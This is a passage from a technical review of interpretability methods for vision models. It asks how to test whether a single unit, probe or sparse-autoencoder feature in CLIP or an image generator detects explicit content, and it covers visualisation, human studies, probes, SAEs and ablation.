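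The lowest scores were more surprising. Goh could push the score well below that of the random pictures, although a picture with no sexual content might seem as safe as possible. The resulting pictures all resembled pleasant landscapes with hills and streams.

The way the network calculates its score explains how this can happen. Its last layer has two neurons, one for explicit and one for safe images. If n and s are their values,

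score = exp(n) / (exp(n) + exp(s)) = 1 / (1 + exp(s − n)).

An image without sexual content keeps n low. The search then has to raise s to lower the score further, which it does by adding whatever the network learned to associate with safe images. Goh concluded that the landscapes were probably an artefact of the negative examples in the training set. If so, they reflect the harmless pictures that Yahoo happened to use rather than an "opposite" of pornography.

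Offert sees a more general problem here. People define "not pornographic" only by what it excludes, but a classifier has to learn it from examples and so gives it positive content, in this case rural scenery. That builds a particular idea of safety into the model, which users cannot examine because Yahoo released the model without its training data. Offert suggests that the scenery was chosen "to improve the training of the model", which goes beyond the evidence. The same landscapes could result from a convenient but unplanned choice of harmless pictures, and neither author had the training data to check.

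Goh also combined the score with the output of a scene classifier to produce pictures that both networks would rate highly. Some look like innocent beaches or canyons, and their sexual elements become obvious only on a second look. The gallery also contains apparent false positives. Five synthetic desert scenes that Goh labels safe scored between 0.06 and 0.9, while five beach scenes with the same label scored at most 0.04.

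These results all concern the network's output score, not a hidden unit. Yahoo trained the network to give explicit images a high score, so we would expect the picture that maximizes the score to be pornographic. This is not evidence that a single unit for such content will form inside a model trained for another purpose, such as CLIP.

The lesson about the low end does apply to hidden units. CLIP's Trump unit has its most negative activations for musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Goh and colleagues had only four labelled images connected with black or gay rights, so they took ten more for each from a web search, and most of these also produced activations roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. These negative activations presumably reflect which topics rarely share a caption with Trump, since none of these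 subjects is the logical opposite of a person. Similarly, if a harmful-content unit is most negative for churches or kittens, the reason is probably that such pictures rarely share a caption with the harmful content on the web.

### Below the peak

The Trump unit is also the best example of how to study a unit over its whole range. Goh and colleagues divided the range from the most negative to the most positive activation into equal intervals and drew a fixed number of images for each, which required checking millions of images to fill the extreme intervals. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing their activations, so that the hypothesis about the unit could not influence the labels. From these labels, they estimated the share of images in each category at each level of activation, and found that more than 90% of the images that activated the unit most strongly were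 related to Trump.

Such a plot shows precision but not recall, and the two can differ greatly. The following figures are for a hypothetical unit and a collection of one million images.

| Activation | Images | Share that are explicit | Explicit images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Middle | 50,000 | 1% | 500 |
| Near zero | 949,900 | 0.1% | 950 |

The top interval contains only 6% of the explicit images, so someone who looked only at the top images would wrongly call this unit an excellent detector of explicit content. In the middle interval, where the unit is clearly active, 99 out of 100 images show something else, which may well be the unit's main subject. Someone who labelled 50 images from each interval would probably still miss the explicit images outside the top interval, because they would find about 48 explicit images at the top and most likely none in the other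 two intervals.

To find images in a category that don't activate the unit, one has to start with images from that category and measure the unit's activations. Goh and colleagues searched the web for eleven public figures "giving a speech at a microphone", removed unclear pictures by hand, and plotted the activations for each person. Because the setting was the same, differences were more likely to come from the person than from the scene. The unit also fired for close associates of Trump such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, but more weakly.

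For a suspected harmful-content unit, the same procedure would look like this:

1. Run a large collection through the model, preferably one that resembles the training data or the images a filter will meet, and record the unit's activation for each image.
2. Divide the full range into about twenty equal intervals and draw the same number of images, perhaps 30, from each.
3. Have at least two people label the images without seeing the activations. The categories should separate explicit sex, non-sexual nudity, swimwear, medical pictures, art, injuries, hate symbols and written words, with room for subjects that nobody expected.
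4. Plot the share of each category in each interval, together with the number of images in the collection that fall into the interval.
5. Collect images of each category from a separate source and plot their activations.

Step 4 shows where along the activation range the proposed name stops fitting. Step 5 shows how many explicit images the unit misses and whether it distinguishes them from swimwear or painted nudes. If the two labellers often disagree, the category is too vague for any unit to match. The work for one unit is modest, with about 600 images for the first plot, but finding enough images for the highest intervals may require a very large collection.

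### What people can predict from the pictures

If pictures explain a unit, a person who has seen them should be able to predict what else will activate it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with units from InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a unit, then two new photographs, and had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

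Participants were right 82% of the time with synthesised reference images. With real photographs, which the researchers intended as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers were almost four seconds faster. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% with synthesised images and 73% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Units hand-picked for clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

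The groups were small, with 10 people in the first experiment and 23 in the second, but the second replicated the first. A more serious limit is that the task favours real photographs. The references and the test images both came from ImageNet, so a participant could match backgrounds as well as subjects. With the bed-linen unit described above, someone could pick the right photograph every time and still believe that the unit responds to nudity. The result is therefore good evidence that top images help people predict a unit's behaviour on similar images, but weaker evidence that they help people find what activates it.

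Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task on a much larger scale, with more than 1,900 online participants and 767 units from nine models. About 76,000 of the 130,000 responses passed their quality checks. The models had between 6.8 million parameters (InceptionV1) and 89 million, and two were CLIP models trained on 400 million images.

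In every model, real photographs made units easier to understand than synthesised images did. Larger models and larger training sets did not help, and units in the newest designs were slightly less clear than those in InceptionV1. In the two CLIP models, units in later layers tended to be clearer than units in early ones, which is mildly encouraging for unit 1543 in the last block. But units within one model differed widely, so an average is a poor guide to any particular unit. The test images also came from ImageNet, not from a set of harmful content.

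Both studies made the task as easy as possible by taking the test photographs from the two ends of the unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues then made it harder for two models, an ordinary ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart. They kept the same reference images but drew the strongly activating test photographs from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations instead of the very top, and made the weakly activating ones similarly less extreme. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, so a unit that was clear in the easy version was not necessarily clear in the harder ones. With synthesised reference images, accuracy fell close to chance once the test photographs were less extreme.

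Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distributions of responses had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of strong responses. This suggests that the weaker images do not belong to a separate mode of behaviour, which would have made the harder test unfair. An image at the 99th percentile is still among the strongest 1%, so a person who names a unit after its top ten images has learned little about the range in which a filter would have to set its threshold.

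### Synthesised images inside the network

One possible reason synthesised images are less helpful than photographs is that the network processes them differently, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Don't trust your eyes*. If a synthesised cat shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units across the layers as a photograph of a cat does.

They tested this on the output units of InceptionV1, because each of those stands for a known class. They chose ten classes at random, synthesised ten images for each, and compared them with photographs that the network had classified correctly. In every layer they ranked the activations for two images and computed the correlation ρ between the rankings. They then put the result on a common scale:

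similarity = (ρ_synthetic − ρ_different) / (ρ_same − ρ_different).

Here ρ_synthetic compares photographs with synthesised images of the same class, ρ_same compares photographs of the same class with each other, and ρ_different compares photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means that the network responds to a synthesised cat as it does to another photograph of a cat, and a value of 0 means that it responds as it does to a photograph from a different class, such as pizza.

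The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some difference would be harmless in early layers, which respond to edges and textures, because a drawing of a cat has different textures from a photograph. But the low values continued into layers that earlier work had described as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

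That is a strong conclusion to draw from an experiment with one network, one visualisation method and ten classes, and hidden units in CLIP might not give the same curve. Even so, it limits what we can infer from the synthesised image for unit 1543. Recognisable anatomy in the image is evidence that such shapes can activate the unit, but not that explicit photographs activate it through those shapes. Top dataset images pass the check automatically because they are photographs, but passing is only a minimum requirement.

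The same paper examines when a visualisation could be guaranteed to be reliable. Let f(x) be the unit's activation for image x, with pixels and activations both scaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose the visualisation works perfectly and gives the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with those two values, f_min and f_max. An arbitrary rule D then turns this information into a predicted activation D(x) for every other image.

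One rule is always available, which is to predict the halfway value (f_min + f_max)/2 for every image. Its error is never more than half the range. The first theorem states that no rule can guarantee better. For every rule and every unit f, there is another unit f′ of the same general type, with exactly the same visualisation, for which

maxₓ | f′(x) − D(x) | ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2.

The proof is simplest with a single input that runs from the lowest point to the highest. One function stays at f_min until halfway and then rises to f_max, while another rises from f_min to f_max by halfway and stays there. They have the same lowest and highest points but differ by the full range at the midpoint, so any prediction there is wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

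The theorem covers neural networks in general, including those that fit some set of training data as well as possible, and functions that always rise with their inputs. A second theorem shows that the visualisation cannot even guarantee a correct answer to whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. That question may have a reliable answer if the activation is known to change only slowly as the pixels change. A full guarantee exists only if the unit is constant or is a straight-line function of a single input, and an image has many thousands of inputs.

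These worst-case results show that a misleading unit with the same visualisation always exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how likely that is. They see no conflict with the human studies, in which people did better than chance, because a viewer's expectations may happen to suit a unit, though the viewer can't know this in advance from the picture. They add that the argument also applies to top dataset images, since two units can share their ten strongest images and differ just below them. For an "NSFW neuron", this is a mathematical form of the problem in the table above, and labelling images from the whole activation range is the practical way to address it.

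Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a model can alter it so that its visualisations show arbitrary content while its behaviour on ordinary images hardly changes. They therefore advise outside auditors not to rely on the method. They still consider visualisations useful for analysing hidden units, but recommend them for exploring a model, not for confirming a hypothesis, and always together with dataset images and other methods. By that standard, the picture of unit 1543 was a good reason to start investigating it.

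### Matching real images instead of maximising

Some newer methods try to make synthesised images more natural without a generator. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) first collects reference images, which for a hidden unit are the patches of training images that activate it most. It then adjusts a synthetic image to match the distribution of the references' activations in earlier layers, rather than to maximise the unit's activation.

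For each channel, the method sorts the activations at all positions from lowest to highest, does the same for the references, and averages the references' sorted lists. If z₍ₖ₎ and r₍ₖ₎ are the k-th values in the two lists and K is the number of positions, the loss for the channel is

(1/K) Σₖ (z₍ₖ₎ − r₍ₖ₎)².

The method minimises the sum over the chosen channels and layers, plus penalties for noise. Sorting discards the positions, so the synthetic image doesn't have to copy any one photograph. The method also discourages the repeated patterns common in older visualisations, because an image with fifty eyes would have far too many high values in the channels that respond to eyes.

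A unit's top images may share a background that has no effect on the unit. VITAL therefore weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the target unit. In one example, background channels were also active in the top images for an animal-ear unit, and the weighting removed most of that background from the visualisation. The weighting is meant to solve the same problem that arose with the bed linen, but it depends on the estimates being right.

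Görgün and colleagues measured how recognisable the images were by using a separate CLIP model to predict the class each image was made for. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was correct for two of the five networks they tested. MACO is an earlier method that fixes part of the image's frequency content to match typical photographs, and the Fourier method is close to Olah and colleagues' procedure.

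| Images | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer (ViT-L-16) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69% | 65% |
| VITAL | 67% | 68% |
| MACO | 13% | 4% |
| Fourier method | 7% | 2% |

In a study with 58 participants, free descriptions of VITAL's images were much closer to the true class than descriptions of other methods' images. Participants also rated VITAL's pictures of hidden units as closer to the reference patches than MACO's. This second test is less informative, because VITAL uses those patches as its target and MACO does not. VITAL still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements, and Görgün and colleagues leave its use on CLIP's vision transformers to future work.

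Recognisable pictures are easier to name, but they are not necessarily more faithful to the unit. VITAL would have an advantage in the layer-by-layer check of Geirhos and colleagues because it optimises for similar activations in earlier layers, so a good result there would be weaker evidence than for an older method. Its dependence on reference images also matters for harmful content, because VITAL has no explicit activations to match if the reference collection contains no explicit pictures. If the top patches are explicit, the synthetic image will probably look explicit too, whatever feature of the patches the unit responds to. A VITAL image is therefore largely a summary of the unit's top photographs, whereas an image synthesised by an older method is at least partly separate evidence about the unit.

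## Comparing the unit with probes and sparse features

When we score a unit on labelled images or look at its top images, we assume that a unit is the right thing to examine. If h(x) is the list of all activations in a layer for image x, then the activation of unit i is eᵢ · h(x), where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. Any other list of weights v, called a direction, also turns an image into a number, v · h(x). We can rank images by that number, look at the top ones and compute an AUROC, just as for a unit. The last convolutional layer of CLIP RN50x4 has 2,560 units and infinitely many directions, so its best detector of explicit images may well not be a unit.

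### Random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared units with random directions by finding the held-out images with the highest values for each. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for a unit shared some stroke, such as a rounded lower curve, but so did the top images for a random direction. The same happened with photographs in AlexNet. They concluded that units are no better than a random set of directions for inspecting a network, and that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole.

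They judged this by eye and gave no score. Network Dissection, which counted matches with human labels, found 80% fewer distinct concepts after a random rotation of one AlexNet layer. Both results can be right. The images with the highest v · h(x) have activations at the same edge of the distribution, and images with similar activations usually look alike, so the top images for any direction tend to share something. A common theme among a unit's top images is therefore weak evidence that the unit is special. It would be more surprising if a random direction picked out a theme named in advance, such as sexual content.

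A rough calculation shows how surprising it is for a single unit to separate explicit from harmless images well. Suppose that the activations of the two kinds of image form two round clouds in 2,560 dimensions, with centres four standard deviations apart. The direction from one centre to the other has an AUROC of 0.998. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with it, and the best of 2,560 random directions reaches about 0.07. Along that best random direction, the centres are only 0.28 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.58. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the true figure could be higher. Anyone who claims to have found an NSFW neuron can measure it by scoring as many random directions as there are units on the same images, and can report the best score next to the unit's.

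### Superposition and redundancy

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has units, by giving each concept a direction of its own and letting these directions overlap slightly. In n dimensions at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but many more can be nearly so. If concept j is present in an image to degree cⱼ(x) and has direction dⱼ of length 1, then

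h(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ(x) dⱼ

and reading off concept i gives

dᵢ · h(x) = cᵢ(x) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ cⱼ(x) (dᵢ · dⱼ).

The second term is interference from the other concepts. It stays small if only a few concepts are present at once, so storing rare concepts this way causes the least interference. A single unit's output, however, mixes every concept whose direction has a component along that unit, so the unit is polysemantic. Since harmful content is rare in most image collections, a unit that responds to it may well respond to something else too.

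Redundancy is the reverse problem, where several units represent one concept. CLIP may be an example, because Goh and colleagues listed both an "erotic" unit and a "toxic" unit that responds partly to sexual content. If one unit detects the concept in photographs and another detects it in drawings, the top unit's recall understates what the whole layer can detect.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, searched for readable directions other than single units. They clustered images by their activations in an early 256-unit layer of a ResNet-50 trained on the tiny images of CIFAR-10, and used each cluster's centre as a direction. They scored each direction by the average visual similarity of its top five images, measured using another network. The cluster directions scored higher than the units, whether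 there were 128, 256 or 512 clusters. They also summed the activations of pairs of units. Most sums were less readable than the better unit of the pair, but a good fraction were more readable, and units that were already clear had the least to gain.

This is only weak evidence for superposition, and it has little bearing on harmful content. Clustering by similar activations is almost bound to produce directions whose top images look alike. The directions' advantage over units was largest when "similar" meant having similar colours, and smaller when it meant belonging to the same class. A gap between directions and units also appeared in untrained networks, so learning cannot fully explain it. The similarity measure matched people's judgements best in early layers, whereas CLIP's reported harmful-content units are near the end of the network.

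Single units also have advantages. People could name most of the CLIP units that Goh and colleagues checked, and a unit needs no further training, so everyone who has the model can examine the same one. Many networks also apply a function to each unit separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. This gives units a role in the computation that a random direction lacks.

Cammarata argued in *Neural networks are already clean* (2026) that units that seem polysemantic often detect one coherent pattern, and that InceptionV1's cat-and-car unit responds to a shape that cats and cars share. Zhang, Lin and colleagues summarise this argument in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) and add that whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on the list of concepts one starts with. CLIP's "toxic" unit may likewise detect a single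 pattern.

### What a linear probe shows

A linear probe uses labelled images to choose its direction. It predicts the probability of the concept as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h(x) + b))),

and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for images with the concept and low for the rest. A unit is the special case in which all weights but one are zero. With enough training images, a probe should therefore do about as well as the best unit or better.

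A probe trained on few images can overfit badly. With 2,560 weights, it can separate 77 images perfectly under almost any labelling, even a random one, so its score on those images doesn't show whether it has learned the concept. Researchers have to test it on other images, and they usually add a penalty for large weights.

Even a probe that passes this test does not show that any one unit holds the concept. For example, 100 units might each separate explicit from harmless images by 0.4 standard deviations, with independent noise. Each unit would have an AUROC of 0.61, too low to distinguish from chance in a search with 50 harmful images. A probe that sums them would separate the two groups by four standard deviations and have an AUROC of 0.998.

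A probe's weights also don't reliably show which units carry information about a concept. Suppose unit 1 responds to both nudity and warm lighting, while unit 2 responds only to warm lighting. The best probe for nudity subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 to cancel the lighting, so unit 2 gets a large weight although it carries no information about nudity. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) warn of this effect in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* and point to another method for estimating the direction in which a concept actually changes the activations.

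A probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information, and neither does a high-scoring unit. Suppose the next layer computes W h(x), where W is its weight matrix. If W w = 0, shifting the activations along w changes the probe's output but nothing in the rest of the network. The probe could therefore be perfect even if the model doesn't use what the probe detects.

### The best unit against a probe

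Pahde and colleagues compared single units with probes on medical images, to find artefacts that a diagnostic model might wrongly rely on, such as band-aids and rulers next to skin lesions or pacemakers in chest X-rays. They also inserted three artefacts of their own: a dark microscope border, a timestamp and extra brightness. In each layer, they picked the best unit on validation images, trained a linear classifier as the probe, and tested both on held-out images.

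The table gives the results for the last block of a ResNet-50. Average precision (AP) is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, it falls sharply when false alarms far outnumber correct detections of a rare concept.

| Artefact | AUROC, best unit | AUROC, probe | AP, best unit | AP, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Ruler | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
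| Microscope border | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Timestamp | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Pacemaker | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Brightness | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The probe has the higher AP for five of the six artefacts. For rulers, the AUROCs are almost the same, but the probe's AP is 0.23 higher, which would matter a great deal to someone building a filter. For the pacemaker, a single unit clearly beat the probe, which can happen when a probe learns incidental features of its training images.

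The layer and the type of network also made a large difference. For brightness in an early layer of VGG16, another convolutional network, the best unit had an AUROC of 0.56, close to chance, while the probe reached 1.00, so the information was present but spread across units. In the last layer of a vision transformer, the best unit for band-aids reached 0.73 and the probe 0.97. Pahde and colleagues point out that no ReLU precedes the units in that layer, so they take both positive and negative values, and a larger value need not mean more of the concept. Searching for an NSFW neuron may therefore turn up less in the CLIP models that use a vision transformer than in RN50x4, even if a probe works well.

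### How a sparse autoencoder finds its features

A sparse autoencoder also looks for directions, but without labels. Its encoder turns the layer's activations h into a longer list z of feature activations, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc (h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The matrices and the constants b come from training. In the simplest version, training minimises

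‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term encourages accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature, which keeps most of them at zero for any given input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A Top-K SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations.

Each SAE feature has a row in W_enc, which determines when it becomes active, and a column in W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. An SAE feature used as a detector is much like a probe, except that its weights are trained for reconstruction, without nudity labels. If the superposition hypothesis is right and the SAE finds the stored directions, one of its features may match a concept that no single unit matches.

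*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scored raw units and SAE features in the last layers of vision-language models for how consistently each responds to one kind of thing. Larger SAEs had more high-scoring features, and measuring consistency with a different image encoder gave a very similar pattern. But these results describe the whole dictionary, so they do not establish that the best SAE feature for explicit images is better than the best raw unit.

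Adding features to an SAE can make its best single feature a worse detector. Zhang and colleagues describe "feature splitting", in which one broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrow ones in a larger SAE. A feature for explicit images might split into separate features for studio photographs, snapshots and drawings, each with low recall for the whole category. They also describe "absorption", in which a general feature does not activate on images that a more specific feature already covers, because training penalizes activating both more heavily. A nudity feature could then miss the most typical pornography.

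Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a useful set of features either. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two image generators, covering five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the data. One Top-K SAE had an explained variance of 0.9997, meaning that it reproduced 99.97% of the variation in the activations, but it used only 1.5% of its features over the last 256,000 training tokens (a token here is one position in the image). Only 0.5% of the features they sampled were active in at least 64 different images, the minimum they required before trying to interpret a feature.

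Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) miss rare concepts most easily. If a concept occurs at one position in 10,000 and shifts the activations by about as much as they typically differ from their average, it accounts for roughly 0.01% of the variance. An SAE could miss it and still reach 0.9997 explained variance. Failing to find a harmful-content feature in an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent the concept.

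### A nudity feature in an image generator

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a single SAE feature can detect nudity. They used SANA-Sprint, a text-to-image model that can generate a picture in one step, and an SAE with 18,432 features trained on one of the model's middle layers. They wrote prompts for 40 scenes, each in a nude and a non-nude version, and generated two images per prompt. They used half of the scenes to choose the feature and the other half, with different prompt templates, to test it. They also added 40 hard negatives to the test, including swimwear, sports clothing, close-ups of faces and bare limbs.

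People labelled the images by what they showed, not what the prompt had asked for. After removing five uncertain ones, Xu and colleagues had 77 images for choosing the feature and 118 for testing it. Of the test images, 35 showed nudity and 83 did not. A feature's score for an image was the average of its 16 highest activations among the 1,024 positions. Feature 4867 had the highest AUROC on the first set and reached 0.980 on the test set. The same feature ranked first when they averaged over other numbers of positions, from 4 to all 1,024, with test AUROCs of 0.979 or 0.980.

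The separate test set was essential because the best of many features can score well by chance. Among 18,432 independent features unrelated to the concept, the best would reach an AUROC of about 0.77 on only 77 images. That chance result would not carry over to new images, so the AUROC of 0.980 on the test set reflects a real association.

The precision of that figure is limited, however. Hanley and McNeil's standard formula gives the sampling error of an AUROC A as

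SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₁n₀),

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For n₁ = 35 nude and n₀ = 83 other images, the standard error is about 0.017, so the data are compatible with anything from roughly 0.95 to nearly 1. The formula assumes independent images, but these came in matched scenes with two images per prompt. If the two were practically copies of each other, the error would be about 0.024.

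Xu and colleagues do not give a separate score for the hard negatives, but the overall AUROC of 0.980 sets a lower limit on it. That figure means that about 58 of the 2,905 pairs of a nude and a non-nude image are ranked in the wrong order. Even if all 58 involved hard negatives, the AUROC against the hard negatives alone would be about 0.96. The feature therefore does not simply respond to bare limbs or swimwear, at least in images this model generated.

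That last condition matters most. Xu and colleagues recorded the activations while the model under study generated each image, so the experiment doesn't show that the feature can sort photographs from the web. The feature might also respond partly to the prompt's request for nudity rather than to nudity in the picture. Most labels probably agreed with the prompts, so the test could hardly separate the two. At least three test images came from prompts that requested nudity but didn't show any, but three are too few to settle the question. Xu and colleagues call the result a controlled demonstration, not a validated moderation system.

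The experiment also has no score for the best raw unit or a probe on the same images. The SAE's AUROC of 0.980 may be better than a raw unit could achieve, or nudity may be so easy to detect in this layer that a unit would have done just as well.

### When one feature is enough

Zhang and colleagues work out when a single SAE feature can match a concept exactly. A feature with a ReLU is active wherever a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, which means on one side of a flat boundary. Let C be the set of activations for images with the concept and D the set for all other images. The convex hull of a set, Conv, is the smallest region that contains it and has no dents or holes. One feature can separate C from D if and only if

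Conv(C) and Conv(D) do not overlap or touch.

Several features together can do more if we require all of them to be active at once. This works for some finite number of features if and only if

Conv(C) contains no point of D and no point that D comes arbitrarily close to.

Suppose that a layer records only the share of bare skin in an image, which is about 30% in swimwear photographs, 60% in explicit ones and 90% in close-ups of newborn babies. No single threshold isolates the explicit images. Two features together can isolate them if one is active above 45% and the other below 75%, because only the explicit images activate both. Each feature would look polysemantic on its own, because it also responds to either the swimwear or the newborn photographs.

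No combination of this kind would work if the harmful images lay at both ends of the line with harmless ones in between. A pooled label such as "unsafe" may well have this pattern, in which case an image should count as unsafe when any one of several features is active.

These theorems are about what some set of features could represent, and they don't guarantee that training will find that set. In tests on artificial two-dimensional data, one feature was enough to pick out a group of points at the edge. For a group surrounded by other groups, the F1-score rose from 0.405 with one ReLU feature to 0.887 with seven. Extra features also helped when the SAE's directions fit the data poorly. In one SAE, the score for a group that a single well-placed feature could have picked out rose from 0.475 with one feature to 0.996 with three.

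Zhang and colleagues then used ten classes of photographs and the activations of DINOv3, a recent image encoder. For tench, a kind of fish, using five ReLU features raised the F1-score from 0.446 to 0.768. Across these ten classes and five classes of restaurant and shop reviews, 13 of the 15 concepts scored best with several features when only ReLU SAEs were used. When Top-K SAEs were also allowed, 12 of the 15 scored best with a single Top-K feature. A Top-K feature stays active only if it ranks above enough of the other features, so those features in effect supply the extra boundaries.

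A single SAE feature, like a linear probe, can separate explicit from harmless images only if one flat boundary can divide them. If a probe separates them on held-out data, that indicates that one direction is nearly enough. If the best SAE feature does much worse than the probe, the cause is the SAE rather than the shape of the concept.

### A fair comparison

Pahde and colleagues did not test SAE features, so neither their study nor the one by Xu and colleagues shows whether an SAE detects nudity better than the best unit does.

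To find out, one would compare the best unit, the best SAE feature, a small group of units or features, and a full probe, all from a single layer of one model. The small group can be a probe limited to, say, five units or five features. All the detectors need the same method of pooling over image positions and the same three sets of images: one to choose or train each detector, one to settle details such as the size of the group, and one for the final test. The test should report AUROC, AP at a realistic base rate, and results on the hard negatives alone for every detector, since the pattern of scores is more informative than which detector scores highest.

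| Result on the test images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The best unit matches the probe | The concept lines up with one unit, and an SAE adds little |
| A few units match the probe, but no single one does | The concept is spread over several units |
| An SAE feature matches the probe, but no unit does | The concept has its own direction, and the SAE found it |
| Only the probe does well | The information is widely spread, or the SAE missed the direction |
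| A group of features beats the probe | The concept needs more than one flat boundary |
| Nothing does well | The layer lacks the information in a simple form, or the labels are poor |

A test set the size of Xu and colleagues' would be too small to distinguish detectors with similar scores. Reducing the standard error of an AUROC near 0.98 from 0.017 to 0.005 would require about 400 nude and 950 other images. The difference between two detectors' scores is usually easier to measure than either score, because both detectors are tested on the same difficult images. Researchers can estimate the error of that difference by repeatedly resampling whole scenes from the test set, with replacement, and recomputing the difference each time. Sampling whole scenes avoids counting near-identical images as independent evidence.

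## Switching the unit off

A unit may separate explicit from harmless images almost perfectly and still have no effect on the model's output. The most direct test is ablation, which means fixing the unit's value and comparing the outputs with and without the change. But whether the output changes a lot or not at all, there is more than one possible explanation.

### Two early results

Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether a classifier depends most on the units that respond to a single class. They measured each unit's class selectivity, which is how much its response varies between classes, then switched units off and recorded the loss of accuracy. In a small network for handwritten digits, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet trained on ImageNet, selectivity was a poor guide to importance. The rank correlation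 between selectivity and importance in the CIFAR-10 networks was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. A review from the same year, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), notes that removing most units had little impact on accuracy. If the same holds for harmful content, having a clear label does not make a unit more likely to matter.

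*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports a more encouraging result on a narrower measure. The researchers set units to zero in the last convolutional layer of a network that sorts photographs into 365 scene types, without retraining it. They then measured how well the network could still tell one scene type from all the others, a test on which guessing scores 50%. They ranked the layer's 512 units by importance on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on held-out images.

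| Units left on | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Feucht and Bau (2024) report in *Neuron Interpretation* that removing the snow unit alone lowers accuracy by 9–10%. Other scenes showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling to 53.0% on average when the 20 most important units for a scene were removed, but by only 3.6 points when the other 492 were removed.

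The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. If only one of 365 equally common classes depends on a unit, removing that unit can lower overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points. Removing the network's 20 ski-resort units left it hardly able to recognise ski resorts but lowered its overall accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. To test a harmful-content unit, researchers therefore have to measure how much accuracy falls on images that show the concept.

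CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so averaging explains less of the result there. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that other units may make up for the loss of one. They cite a replication in which removing single units gave results that agreed with Morcos and colleagues, but removing many together suggested that selective units are useful. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that ablation removes a unit from a network that trained with it. The test therefore can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit.

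*Understanding the Role of Individual Units* also covers generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. In one that draws churches, switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree area, and the model drew the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added doors in plausible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky. These units clearly influence the picture, although other units must contribute to the remaining trees. In a network that draws kitchens, one unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would have a large window, but some pictures had windows while the unit was inactive.

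### Running the test

Let a be the unit's activation for an image, r the value that replaces it, and f an output of interest, such as CLIP's match between the image and a sexual caption. For a small change,

change in f ≈ (r − a) × ∂f/∂a,

where ∂f/∂a is the sensitivity of the output to the unit. The effect therefore depends both on how far the replacement moves the activation and on how strongly the rest of the network responds.

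Switching a unit off means replacing its output with a value r, usually zero. Zero makes sense after a ReLU, where a unit outputs zero when the feature it detects is absent. Without a ReLU, the unit may never output zero. If it outputs 4 for harmless images and 6 for explicit ones, setting it to zero changes its output by at least 4, although the two groups differ by only 2. Any damage that follows is therefore weak evidence about whether the unit represents nudity.

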